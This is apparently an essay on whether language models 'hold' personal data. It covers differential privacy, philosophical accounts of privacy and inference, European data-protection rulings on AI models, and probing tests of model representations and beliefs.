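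### How much one record may change

Differential privacy asks for slightly less than Dalenius did. One person's record may affect the result, but only a little. Let $K$ be the procedure that turns a database into a published result, with some chance built in, and let $D$ and $D'$ be any two databases that differ in one person's record. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

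$$\Pr[K(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \Pr[K(D') \in S]$$

When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the record makes no difference to the result. The larger $\varepsilon$ is, the more the result can depend on the record. Nissim and colleagues suggest values between about 1/1000 and 1. The definition compares the result with Mary's record to the result without it, so anything that other people's records would have revealed anyway does not count. Her higher premium does not count either, since the study would have reached the same finding without her. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) lists a model trained on sensitive data among the things that somebody might release, so the result need not be a table of figures.

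An old survey method shows how a procedure can satisfy the definition. *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a post on the blog "Ted is writing things", applies it to a survey about illegal drugs. Each person flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands on heads. If it lands on tails, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user then says yes 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so $\varepsilon$ is about 1.1. Anyone who says yes can still deny using drugs, because the coin may have produced the answer. But the researcher can estimate how common drug use is. If 400 people out of 1,000 say yes, about 250 of those answers came from the coin. The other 150 came from the roughly 500 people who answered truthfully, which suggests that about 30% use drugs.

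The definition also limits how certain an observer can become. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 1 and that the observer already knows every record except Mary's. Before seeing the result, the observer thinks it is 50% likely that Mary took part, which is odds of 1 to 1. On seeing a result $O$, the observer multiplies those odds by how much likelier $O$ is with Mary's record than without it:

$$\frac{P(\text{in} \mid O)}{P(\text{out} \mid O)} = \frac{P(O \mid \text{in})}{P(O \mid \text{out})} \times \frac{P(\text{in})}{P(\text{out})} \le e^{1} \times 1 \approx 2.72$$

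Odds of 2.72 to 1 equal a probability of 2.72/3.72, or about 73%. A result that pointed the other way could lower the observer's estimate no further than 27%. An observer who began at 10% could reach only about 23%. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, set out precisely how the guarantee limits what such an observer can infer, whatever else the observer knows.

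Each further study of the same people weakens the protection, because the values of $\varepsilon$ add up. After two studies at $\varepsilon = 1$, the observer who began 50% sure could be 88% sure. At $\varepsilon = 5$, as the blog post points out, an observer can go from 10% to 94% sure, so the label "differentially private" means little without the value of $\varepsilon$.

This helps the politician only if the developer trained the model with a procedure that meets the definition. The developer can then truthfully say that the model holds patterns and very little that depends on any one record. Statistical training alone does not guarantee this.

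A developer who uses differential privacy has to decide what counts as one person's record. This is fairly easy with patient files but much harder with the web, where the politician's birthplace may appear on the council's page, in a newspaper and on three other sites. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) explains that the guarantee for any $k$ people's records together is $k\varepsilon$. If the developer treats each web page as a separate record and trains with $\varepsilon = 1$, the five pages together have the weaker guarantee of $\varepsilon = 5$, at which 10% can become 94%.

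### Is Mary's premium a privacy matter?

The 73% limit applies only to what Mary's own record gives away, not to what anyone can work out about her from other people's records. The US Census Bureau acknowledges this. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) repeats the Bureau's example of Bob, who lives in Montana, where 89.4% of respondents described themselves as white and of no other race. Anyone can guess Bob's answer with high confidence without using his confidential census form.

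Some computer scientists think a definition that permits this leaves out something important. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) treated this kind of inference as an attack on differential privacy, and inferred private facts about people with some accuracy whether they had given their data, withheld it or lied. In *Inferential or Differential*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2012) called the missing protection "inferential privacy" and argued that privacy laws require it. They also questioned the proof that Dalenius's goal is impossible, because it models the snooper as a computer and a human might behave differently. That doubt makes little difference in Mary's case, because her insurer needs only a table of premiums.

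The dispute became public in 2021, as the Census Bureau prepared to use differential privacy for its 2020 figures. Kenny and colleagues used the Bureau's trial data to predict the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions seemed as accurate as those from the older data, and the researchers concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) replied that Kenny's team had confused learning that smoking causes cancer with reading patients' files, and that calling the first a violation would be "to define science to be a privacy attack". It also argued that predicting race from a name and address is not about the individual, because the prediction changes if she moves to another neighborhood or changes her name.

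Their last argument holds for the method but not for the prediction. A doctor's diagnosis would also change if the patient had different symptoms, but it is still about the patient. The table that relates surnames and neighborhoods to race describes nobody in particular, but once somebody enters a voter's name and address, the result is a claim about that voter, and often a correct one. HmbBfDI makes a similar distinction when it exempts the model but not its output.

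A more careful version of the position counts an unwanted inference as a privacy breach only if the use of the person's own data caused it. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) takes this position, while accepting that the inference may raise someone's insurance premiums. The definition suits an agency deciding what to publish, because the agency can control what it does with Mary's record. It is less clear why Mary should care only about how her own record is used. Nissim and colleagues answer that people can't expect more privacy than they would have had by staying out of the study, since they can't stop others from taking part.

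The philosopher Jakob Mainz gives the position a moral basis in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (2022). Mainz argues that someone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one example, Jones often tells his neighbor Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data, finds that owners of such trucks tend to vote Republican, and correctly concludes that Jones probably does too. Jones would rather Tim did not know, but Mainz does not see how Tim could have wronged him if every step was legitimate.

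Mainz allows that an inference can reduce someone's privacy and denies only that it violates a right. The principle does not clear companies that obtained the original information illegitimately, and Mainz is willing to concede that many did. One supporting argument is that merely having a thought cannot violate anyone's rights, which fits Tim's curiosity better than it fits an insurer that charges Mary more.

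Rainer Mühlhoff, who lectures on the ethics of AI, argues in *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination and social sorting* that predictions of this kind do violate privacy. On this view, a violation happens whenever somebody uses many other people's data to predict sensitive information about a person against their will or without their knowledge. Mühlhoff calls this idea of privacy the antagonist of differential privacy. When a company promises anonymity, people with little to hide become more willing to share their data, and the company can then use the resulting model to sort everybody else. Mühlhoff also suspects that industry promotes differential privacy for this reason, but offers no evidence of the motive. The first part of the complaint doesn't depend on that motive, because a promise that protects the volunteers in a study doesn't protect the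 people whom an insurer later judges by its findings.

Supporters of differential privacy acknowledge that people may want protection from inferences based on general patterns. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* grants that such an inference "might feel like a privacy harm" to people who did not realize that something they had made public was a clue to something they wanted to hide. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) points out that banning such inferences would prevent most scientific research, but suggests that policymakers who want more protection than differential privacy provides could add rules on how organizations use data.

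The retired teacher is in Mary's position. Even if a developer trained a chatbot without any record of hers, and with an $\varepsilon$ as small as a usable model allows, the chatbot might still estimate her age from her pension and her late husband. It would combine a pattern learned from other people's writing with details she gave when she asked about her knee.

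## The view that information which can be retrieved is already held

Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one person's record. The third view is based instead on what someone could get out of the finished model. On this view, if a voter can type the politician's name into a chatbot and get the right birthplace, the model holds the birthplace, even if no voter ever asks and the model's file doesn't look like a biography.

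People defend this view with two arguments, which they often conflate. Philosophers who hold the control account of privacy argue that someone can wrong you before anyone has learned anything about you. European regulators argue that data are personal if someone could realistically use them to learn about an identifiable person. The legal argument supports the view more directly than the philosophical one.

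### The telephone nobody used

In *Too Much Info*, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020) defend the control account of the right to privacy. In their main example, Smith secretly taps Jones's telephone with a device that doesn't interfere with Jones's property. Jones is on vacation for several months, so nobody uses the phone and Smith hears nothing. They think Smith has clearly violated Jones's right to privacy. The access account cannot explain why, because Smith has not accessed any of Jones's conversations.

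An access theorist might answer that Smith did learn that nobody was using the phone. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt grant this but point out that the violation would be just as clear if the tap had broken without Smith noticing.

Mainz and Uhrenfeldt conclude that the right to privacy protects only "negative control", the ability to stop somebody who is trying to get the information. If Smith likes to tell Jones about his sex life and Jones puts his fingers in his ears, Smith can no longer pass on the information, but Jones has done nothing wrong. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt add that another person must be responsible for the loss of control. If the wind blows a diary out of your bag and a passer-by who picks it up can't help reading a line, you have lost control and he has learned something, but he has not violated your rights.

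They use this condition to argue that the stranger in Macnish's coffee shop did nothing wrong because the owner had left his diary there himself, not because she didn't read it. That may be right, but the wind example shows only that access is not enough for a violation, which an access theorist can accept. A fairer test would be a case where the stranger takes the diary out of the owner's bag but doesn't open it. People disagree about that case, as they do about the burglar whom the police arrest before he can read what he stole.

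The wiretap also differs from a model's weights in that Jones's phone had no conversations on it. If the example works, it shows that Smith can violate a right even when there is no information for him to get, so it can't show that retrievable information is already held. It supports the narrower claim that "nobody looked" is not a complete defense for someone who set out to make looking possible.

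### The neighbor's X-ray device

The main objection to control accounts is that they count too many things as a loss of privacy. The standard example comes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who in 1975 imagined that her neighbor invents an X-ray device that lets him see through walls. Going home and closing the door no longer stops him from watching her, so she has lost control over who can look at her. But she thinks he does not violate her right to privacy until he points the device at her house. If losing control were enough, he would have violated the right of everyone on the street as soon as he built the device.

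Mainz and Uhrenfeldt agree with Thomson about the neighbor. They answer by distinguishing negative control from "republican control", which they adapt from Philip Pettit's idea that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. You lose republican control as soon as somebody is able to get your information, but you lose negative control only when somebody tries to get it and you can't stop them. The neighbor has taken Thomson's republican control but not her negative control, whereas Smith took both from Jones.

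This deals with the X-ray device but makes one of their conclusions harder to reach. They say that the NSA violates people's right to privacy by storing their data, even if no employee ever looks at it. Since being able to look is not a violation, they need to say what the NSA has attempted. The best answer is probably that gathering the data was an attempt to get access, as tapping the phone was. The same answer would apply to a company that took private files to train a model. It would not obviously apply to a second company that later downloads the model and could ask it about the people in those files, but never does. The second company is in the neighbor's position. A control theorist who wants to say that it has wronged those people must go back to republican control and accept the conclusion that Thomson found absurd.

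Mainz and Uhrenfeldt accept some conclusions of this kind. They imagine a country where the law requires everyone to give very personal information to one of fifty companies at age 20. Sarah dislikes 48 of them and picks at random between the other two. They think her right is still violated, despite her considerable say in who gets the information, because she could not refuse all fifty. They add that modern democracies constantly infringe people's privacy in the same way, by accessing their finances and medical records, and that other considerations can justify this. Their position is coherent, but it makes "you violated my privacy" a much milder accusation than most people intend.

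The definition also seems to miss some violations. Suppose a woman's flatmate takes her diary from an unlocked drawer and reads it while she is in the next room with the key. She could have prevented this by locking the drawer or walking in on him, so she never lost negative control, but he still violated her right to privacy.

### Being the source of what others learn

Another version of the control account uses a thought experiment from the debate about free will. A voter has a chip in his head that would make him vote for Obama if he showed any sign of doing otherwise. He decides on Obama by himself, so the chip does nothing. The vote is still his own even though he could not have voted differently.

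Suppose that a stranger plans to read your diary at three o'clock and is too strong for you to stop. At five to three, knowing nothing about her plan, you ask her to read the last entry, and she reads it because you asked. You could not have kept the entry from her, but she learned it through your choice. On this version, privacy consists of "source control", which you have as long as any information about you that reaches someone does so because you meant it to.

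On this view, an unread database does not reduce anyone's privacy, because nobody has accessed the information in it. Collecting the data may still be wrong for other reasons, as Macnish argued. So a philosopher can hold a control account and still agree with the NSA on the point that was supposed to separate control accounts from access accounts. It may help that the two kinds of theory are not always about the same thing. Lundgren observes that control is arguably more intuitive as an account of the *right* to privacy than of privacy itself.

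The retired teacher chose to mention her pension and her late husband. Under the source control account, whether she meant information to flow can be judged by the conditions for informed consent, which include understanding what is at issue. By that standard, if an employee used a probe to read her age group from the activations, she would be the right kind of source for the pension but not for the age. Until somebody does that, she has lost no privacy.

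Of these versions, only republican control fits the claim that retrievable information is already held, and Mainz and Uhrenfeldt reject that version as a test for violations.

### What a developer has to show

The legal argument does not depend on when someone's rights were violated. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data, noting that national authorities had no common position. The EDPB answered in December that such models are not always anonymous.

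The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) first ruled out anonymity for models that developers build to give out information about particular people, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of somebody's voice to imitate it. It said that in other models, personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights in mathematical form. Information can relate to a person even if only software can pick it out, so the EDPB does not treat a lack of readable records as proof that a model is anonymous.

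A developer who claims that a model is anonymous has to meet two conditions for every person in the training data. The likelihood that anybody could extract personal data about that person directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that anybody would obtain such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. Both likelihoods depend on all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

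Whether someone is reasonably likely to extract personal data from a model depends on how distinctive the records are, who can access the model, what else they would need to know, what it would cost them, and how the technology is developing. Regulators may therefore demand more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use. Testing a model against well-known attacks shows only whether it resists those attacks. The developer also has to document all this. If the documents are unconvincing, a regulator that has extracted nothing from the model can still find that the developer failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

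The condition about every person is difficult for a large chatbot to meet. Users expect it to give presidents' birthplaces, and it usually does. Nobody may be able to extract the local politician's details, but the model would still fail because it gives out facts about more famous people. It is hard to see how a general-purpose chatbot trained on the web could pass, though the EDPB insists on judging case by case. A small model trained on patient files with differential privacy, a technique the EDPB recommends considering, has a much better chance.

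If a model fails the test, the developer can't treat it as anonymous and so exempt from the law. Failing does not establish that the model holds anything about the politician in particular. The EDPB also counts inaccurate personal data obtained through statistical inference, so a wrong birthplace can count against the developer just as a correct one can.

If a model contains personal data, another company that uses it should first have checked whether the developer trained it lawfully, in detail that depends on the risks. If the developer broke the law in training but can demonstrate that running the finished model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach doesn't affect its later use. Developers who pass the EDPB's test would thus get much of the legal relief that HmbBfDI would give all developers.

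### Does a filter remove anything?

Developers often put a filter between the model and the user to block answers containing personal details. One objection is that the filter does not change what the model contains, and the EDPB accepts a version of this. It says that output measures may make users less likely to obtain personal data through queries but may do nothing to stop somebody with direct access from extracting it, so regulators should consider direct access as well. The company that runs the chatbot always has that access and can switch the filter off.

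Germany's federal data protection commissioner asked for opinions on this and related questions between July 10 and August 31, 2025. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026), a talk by two members of the commissioner's staff, summarized 30 submissions, more than half from business. One question was how to respond when people ask to see, correct or delete what a model holds about them. Measures around the model, such as filters, made up 76% of the answers. Only 4% thought machine unlearning, which tries to remove specific information from trained weights, was ready to use.

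The summary calls filtering *Symptombekämpfung* (treating the symptoms), but also the only practical option at present. Deleting the data would mean removing it from the training text and retraining the model, which many consider too expensive. One respondent doubted that unlearning could work even in principle. Even if a developer removed every official picture of Mickey Mouse, the model would probably still have the concept from copies and references. The same would apply to a politician's birthplace that appears on five websites.

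The objection to filters fits the third view less well than it appears to. If a model holds whatever people can realistically get out of it, then a filter that made retrieval unrealistic for everyone would mean the model no longer held the information. Anyone who insists that the information is still in the model is relying on something other than retrieval, such as the structure of the weights. A consistent defender of the view would ask who can get past the filter. For a chatbot on a company's website, that may be a few employees and some determined attackers. If the company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can avoid the filter, because nothing forces them to install it.

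### Is the model itself personal data?

Henrik Nolte, Michèle Finck and Kristof Meding went further than the EDPB in a 2025 position paper addressed to machine-learning researchers. They argued that large language models reproduce training data, word for word or in a more general form, and that some models are therefore themselves personal data. People could then demand to access, correct or delete the information about them in the weights. A researcher who uploaded such a model to a public site like Hugging Face would have legal duties toward the people it describes.

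There is a practical reason to treat a whole model as personal data, even though a filing cabinet containing one letter about the politician isn't itself personal data. A clerk can take the letter out, but nobody can yet reliably find and remove the part of a model that carries the politician's birthplace. The legal duties therefore have to apply to the whole model file or to none of it. That is a good reason to regulate the file, but it comes from the limits of current tools and is little evidence of what the model knows.

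California's legislators adopted the idea of retrieval unusually plainly. Assembly Bill 1008, signed in September 2024 and in effect since January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy law to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed files, encrypted files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". Because the wording concerns what a system can output, a filter that reliably blocks personal information might matter more there than under the EDPB's test, which also covers direct access to the model. The amendment probably gives the politician little protection, since the law excludes much information that is already public.

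Courts in Munich and London reached different answers to a similar question in copyright cases. The comparison is limited because copyright protects a particular form of words, while a chatbot can reveal someone's birthplace in any words.

### Identifiable to whom?

The EU's Court of Justice has made it clearer that the same data can be personal for one organization but not for another. The case followed the collapse of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. According to the court's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It invited them to comment. According to the law firm Garrigues, the SRB sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in June 2019. The comments carried codes in place of names, and only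 the SRB could match the codes to people.

Several people complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte might receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023, and the Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment on September 4, 2025.

Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) lists three main points. Personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them. Pseudonymized data, which have codes in place of names, are not always personal data for the recipient. The duty to inform people applies when an organization collects the data, so the SRB was not exempt just because Deloitte didn't know who anyone was. The case concerned the EU institutions' data protection law, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies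 Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR uses identical definitions. Mondaq's *It's Nothing Personal* calls the ruling a departure from the earlier assumption that pseudonymized data stay personal for everyone as long as someone has the key.

A company that downloads somebody else's language model might argue that it is in Deloitte's position, because it has never seen the training data and can't connect the weights to anyone. This argument fails for the politician, because a voter who uses the chatbot already has the name and can type it in to get the fact, whereas Deloitte had no names and could not tell whose comment it was reading. The argument is stronger for information that a model would reproduce only if somebody first typed in a long passage from a private document that the company does not have.

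If the Court is right, whether data are personal depends on the file, who has it and what else they have. This is a sensible way to assign duties, because an organization should be answerable for its ability to look people up and has little to answer for if it can't. But it is a strange way to describe what is inside a model, since moving the file to another computer does not change the weights.

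In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which tried to change the definition of personal data. White writes that under the amendment, data would not necessarily be personal even if somebody could use them to identify an individual. Rudl (2026) explains in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Commission wanted to take pseudonymized data out of the GDPR's scope, partly to make it easier to train AI. Member states had opposed the change since February 2026. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

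The position the member states agreed on October 21, 2026 drops the change. Rudl says the definition only *ostensibly* stays the same, because the member states also want new rules on pseudonymization that would make AI training easier. They would let companies with a "legitimate interest" train on personal data without pseudonymizing it, although people could object. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can start only after that. For now, the existing definition applies, and the EDPB's opinion remains the main guidance on how to apply it to models.

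The German consultation did not settle the question either. Two thirds of the respondents wanted to judge each model by its risks, a sixth thought language models were always anonymous, and a sixth thought they never were. One public body argued that a model is always anonymous because training cuts the text into tokens. Another set such demanding conditions for anonymity that it treats language models as not anonymous on principle. Respondents also disagreed about the risk of extraction, which they described as real or high in 37% of answers and low in 27%. Some called it low because they expected only public figures' data to come out.

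Bitkom's *Stellungnahme datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025), a submission from a digital industry association, stresses that models are not databases and that training is meant to find patterns. *Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025), from the civil-society group D64, warns that strict anonymization could take away a language model's central function of representing and connecting knowledge about the real world. D64 meant this as a criticism of strict anonymization. But if a chatbot is useful partly because it can tell users who people are, it is hard to maintain that it holds nothing about them.

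Bortnikov and Gosten note that the "always anonymous" position contradicts the EDPB's opinion, but they were reporting respondents' views, not a ruling. The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, has since suggested areas where new legislation might help, including the processing of data that models have memorized. Legislators would have no reason to regulate this processing if models never held such data.

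## The view that a model knows what it uses as information

On the fourth view, a model knows something about a person only if one of its internal states carries information about that person, the model relies on the state because it carries that information, and the state could be wrong. The model would therefore know the retired teacher's age group only if her age affected the advice about the stairs. The retrieval view would count the model as holding her age group even without that effect, provided the chatbot's provider could easily read it from the activations.

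Philosophers call such a state a representation, and most think that knowing something requires more than representing it. The philosophers who turned these conditions into tests for language models were thinking of grammar and general facts, so the tests need some adapting to apply to the teacher.

### Representing her age

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and works out how to check them with probes. She divides the model at the layer where the researcher reads the activations. The earlier layers turn the teacher's message into these activations, and the later layers turn them into an answer.

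Her first condition is that the activations bear information about the property. If $Z$ is a user's age group and $h$ is the activations, the information is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is an observer's uncertainty about a user's age group before seeing the activations, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose that half of all users are over 60, so the observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about each user. If a probe always names one group with 90% confidence and is right nine times out of ten, about 0.47 bits remain. The activations then carry at least 0.53 bits, and a better probe might find more. This information is a statistical relationship between activations and age across many users, so someone who had seen only the teacher's activations could not tell anything about her age from them.

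The model must also use the information to do its task. To test this, a researcher would remove the information about the teacher's age from the model's activations, without changing anything else, and see whether the answer gets worse. If the model now gives her a timetable suited to a 40-year-old, it had been using her age.

Changing only the information about age is difficult, because the same numbers carry information about many properties. If the change also makes it less clear what kind of operation the teacher had, the timetable will get worse for a reason unrelated to age. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions before and after the change. The change must also make every plausible probe for age fail, not just the one the researcher trained, because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the teacher's age. Real experiments,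 including steering, meet these requirements only approximately.

Harding's test counts a model as using information only if the answer gets worse without it, which has an odd consequence. Suppose that the chatbot also explains everything twice because of her age, and she finds this patronizing. Removing her age would improve that part of the answer, so the test would not count her age as used there. For questions about privacy or bias, a change in the answer seems enough to count as use.

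Finally, the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, a 35-year-old widow might draw a disability pension and have had the same operation. If the model's activations represent her as a woman in her seventies and the chatbot tells her to take the stairs slowly, correcting the activations should improve the advice. A system whose activations carry no information about age can't be wrong about it in this way.

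*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this last condition. Harding wanted representation to explain a model's successes and misrepresentation to explain its failures, but a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success at a particular task. The paper also objects to tying representation to a task at all. On Harding's definition, a chatbot might represent the teacher's age when it advises her about stairs but not when it suggests a recipe. That may suit a researcher studying one task, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to say what a general-purpose chatbot has inferred about her.

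### From representation to belief

Knowledge usually requires belief, which is more demanding than representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for counting a representation as a belief, each of which can be met to varying degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for an internal mark that a model uses to tag sentences as true or false and then to choose its output. In the teacher's case, the sentence would be "The user is over 70."

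The first standard is accuracy. What a researcher decodes from the mark should usually be right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, such as the ages of users who have made their age obvious. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, because other properties can coincide with the one the researcher wants. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that seemed to separate true sentences from false ones. On one set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included sentences containing "not". A probe for age might likewise be detecting mentions of a pension rather than age.

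A belief should also be coherent with other beliefs. If the model represents the teacher as over 70, it should also represent her as not under 60 and as born before 1970. Rewording her message without changing its meaning should not change these representations. Uniformity means that the model represents her age in the same way across subjects, whether she asks about her knee, a train journey or a birthday card. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity for truth in general. Other researchers had found that the direction in the activations that separates true from false can differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities.

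Their last standard, use, resembles Harding's but is harder to test, because a belief's effects depend on the system's goals. A chatbot whose goal was to sell the teacher a stairlift would benefit as much from knowing her age as one whose goal was to help her recover, but the two would say quite different things.

They do not require beliefs to last. People expect each other's beliefs to stay fairly stable from day to day, but a chatbot's belief about the teacher might exist only while it processes her conversation.

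### The doctor who happens to be a man

Knowledge must at least be true, but a true belief can be a matter of luck. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) translates five definitions from philosophers into tests for language models. One requires only a true belief that is consistent with everything else the model believes. Another also requires a justification, such as sound reasoning or a source in the training data. A third requires the belief to result from "intellectual virtue", which means roughly that the believer got it right because it was aiming at the truth. A fourth requires the belief to lead to correct predictions about related matters. The fifth treats knowledge as too basic to define, and Fierro and colleagues advise against using it for models.

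The definitions can disagree about whether a model knows a particular fact. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do. These answers contradict each other, so the model did not know that platypuses are mammals by the strict consistency test. It did know this by the justification test, because it gave correct reasons when asked to explain step by step. It also passed the prediction test, since beliefs about mammals are mostly right about platypuses.

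Stereotypes show more clearly why truth is not enough. In a toy example of Harding's, GPT-3 is given a sentence in which a doctor told a patient "she was unwell", and it identifies the patient as the one who is ill. When "she" is changed to "he", it identifies the doctor instead, possibly because it represents doctors as male.

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot which shoes to buy for long shifts, mentioning his job but not his sex. The chatbot's training text contained far more male doctors than female ones, so its activations represent him as a man and it recommends men's shoes. He is a man, but half of the doctors who use this chatbot are women, and it would have given any of them the same answer.

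This could easily meet the standards for belief. The model's representation of users' sex may be accurate overall, because most users give better clues than their job. It may also be coherent and work the same way across subjects, and it clearly affected the answer. The belief can pass because the standards require it to be accurate rather than reasonable. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonableness instead, but decided against it because it is much harder to test.

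The chatbot's belief that the doctor is a man is still a poor candidate for knowledge. The chatbot was right by luck, the generalization behind the belief is false of the doctors who use the chatbot, and nothing in the process depended on whether this particular doctor was a man. The belief therefore fails the justification and virtue tests. It could pass the consistency test, which is a reason to doubt that consistency and truth are enough for knowledge. Defenders of that definition exclude lucky guesses because a guess isn't a belief, but that doesn't exclude this case, since the chatbot has a settled representation that happens to be right.

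Fierro and colleagues describe research that suggests a way to detect such cases. The researchers exclude facts that a model still predicts correctly after they delete the crucial parts of the question, since the model must be guessing. A researcher could similarly delete everything from the doctor's message except his job. If the activations still represent him as a man with the same confidence, his job alone was enough to produce that representation.

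The teacher's case is much closer to knowledge. If she had been 40, she would probably not have written about a pension, a late husband and a worrying flight of stairs, so the activations would probably have been different. These clues are good evidence that she is over 60, though weaker evidence that she is in her seventies. The model would get the young widow's age wrong from the same clues, but a method doesn't have to be infallible to produce knowledge.

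Fierro and colleagues also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists, whether language models know anything at present. Of the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, while the computer scientists were almost evenly split. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but better models would not persuade everyone, since a third of the philosophers said that language models could not know anything even in theory.

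### Does losing privacy take knowledge?

Philosophers who define privacy by what others know face the same choice between knowledge and something weaker. In David Matheson's "broad ignorance theory", only knowledge reduces privacy. In *The Epistemic Account of Privacy*, Blaauw (2013) objects that privacy comes in degrees and that states weaker than knowledge can reduce it.

Suppose you killed your cat and a neighbor believes you did because of a lucky guess. Blaauw thinks you still have your privacy, because true belief without a good reason is not enough to take it away. But suppose Bill tells a secret to a compulsive liar, who for once tells the truth and repeats it to John. John can't acquire knowledge from such an unreliable source, but Blaauw thinks Bill has still lost a little privacy, because John has some minimal connection to the truth.

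Chatbot users are quite often in John's position. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about a local politician's divorce, and the chatbot answers correctly but often invents such details. The voter may then have a true belief that isn't knowledge. On Matheson's account, the politician has lost no privacy, which is hard to accept if the voter then tells the whole town. On Blaauw's account, the politician loses some privacy at once and more if the voter confirms the story.

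Don Fallis, whose liar example Blaauw borrowed, replaces knowledge with "cognizance". On his view, you lose privacy about a fact when the fact itself causes someone, in an appropriate way, to believe it. This condition separates the teacher's case from the doctor's quite well. The teacher's age is part of the reason she has a pension to mention, so her age helped cause the chatbot's representation of it. The chatbot inferred the doctor's sex from his job, and his actual sex played no part. Blaauw thinks a causal test is too narrow and that any epistemic relation should count.

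Blaauw, like most of these philosophers, requires the belief to be true. If someone reads a diary and forms a false belief about its owner, the owner loses no privacy with respect to that belief. The chatbot's mistake about the young widow's age would therefore not reduce her privacy. Schneider (2025), in *Can privacy be diminished by falsehoods?*, finds this unsatisfying and discusses a case from Klemens Kappel, who holds that privacy "depends inversely on epistemic access". A burglar with poor German reads a letter in Adam's house and concludes that Adam belongs to a neo-Nazi party, when the letter actually rejects his application. Kappel thinks the burglar has wronged Adam without reducing his privacy, because such acts are wrong on account of how someone gets at the information. Schneider suggests either treating them as attempted violations or accepting that some falsehoods reduce privacy.

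### Holmes and the rare condition

The teacher chose to tell the chatbot about her pension. If the chatbot had only worked out her age from what she said, it is not obvious that anyone could have violated her rights.

Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson think that an inference can violate someone's rights. In their example, Sherlock Holmes listens to Annabel's stories and deduces that she has a rare genetic condition, which she has tried hard to keep private. They say that Holmes infringes her right to privacy as soon as he makes any effort to work it out, because she did not waive her right to keep the condition private by telling him the stories.

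A chatbot's deductions are usually less certain than Holmes's are supposed to be. Munch (2021), in *Don't Look*, analyzes inferences of the form "Most Fs are Gs; *a* is an F; so *a* is probably a G." For example, most people who write about a pension and a late husband are over 60, and the teacher writes about both, so she is probably over 60. Such an inference may justify high confidence but not outright belief. This difference matters for any account on which privacy violations require knowledge or belief, and Munch complains that earlier arguments ignored it.

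Munch himself starts from what makes privacy violations objectionable and asks whether those reasons still apply when the snooper can learn only that something is very probable. They often do, since an insurer that charges older people more, or a bigot looking for someone to harass, does not need certainty. Munch concludes that statistical inferences can violate the right to privacy. He also notices a puzzle about misleading evidence. If the facts make it very probable that the young widow is over 60, somebody who learns of that probability has learned something true about the evidence but is further from knowing her actual age, and it is unclear whether this reduces her privacy.

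Mainz, who defended Tim's guess about his neighbor's politics, would let Holmes draw any conclusion from stories he obtained legitimately. This view is harder to accept in Annabel's case than in the case of Jones and his truck, because Annabel was trying to hide the fact and Holmes was trying to find it. The effort seems to matter more than how certain the conclusion is.

In *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, Munch argues that every act that violates the right to privacy is a form of inquiry, which involves having a question in mind and taking steps to answer it. This includes people who inquire badly, such as someone who reads a diary and misunderstands all of it.

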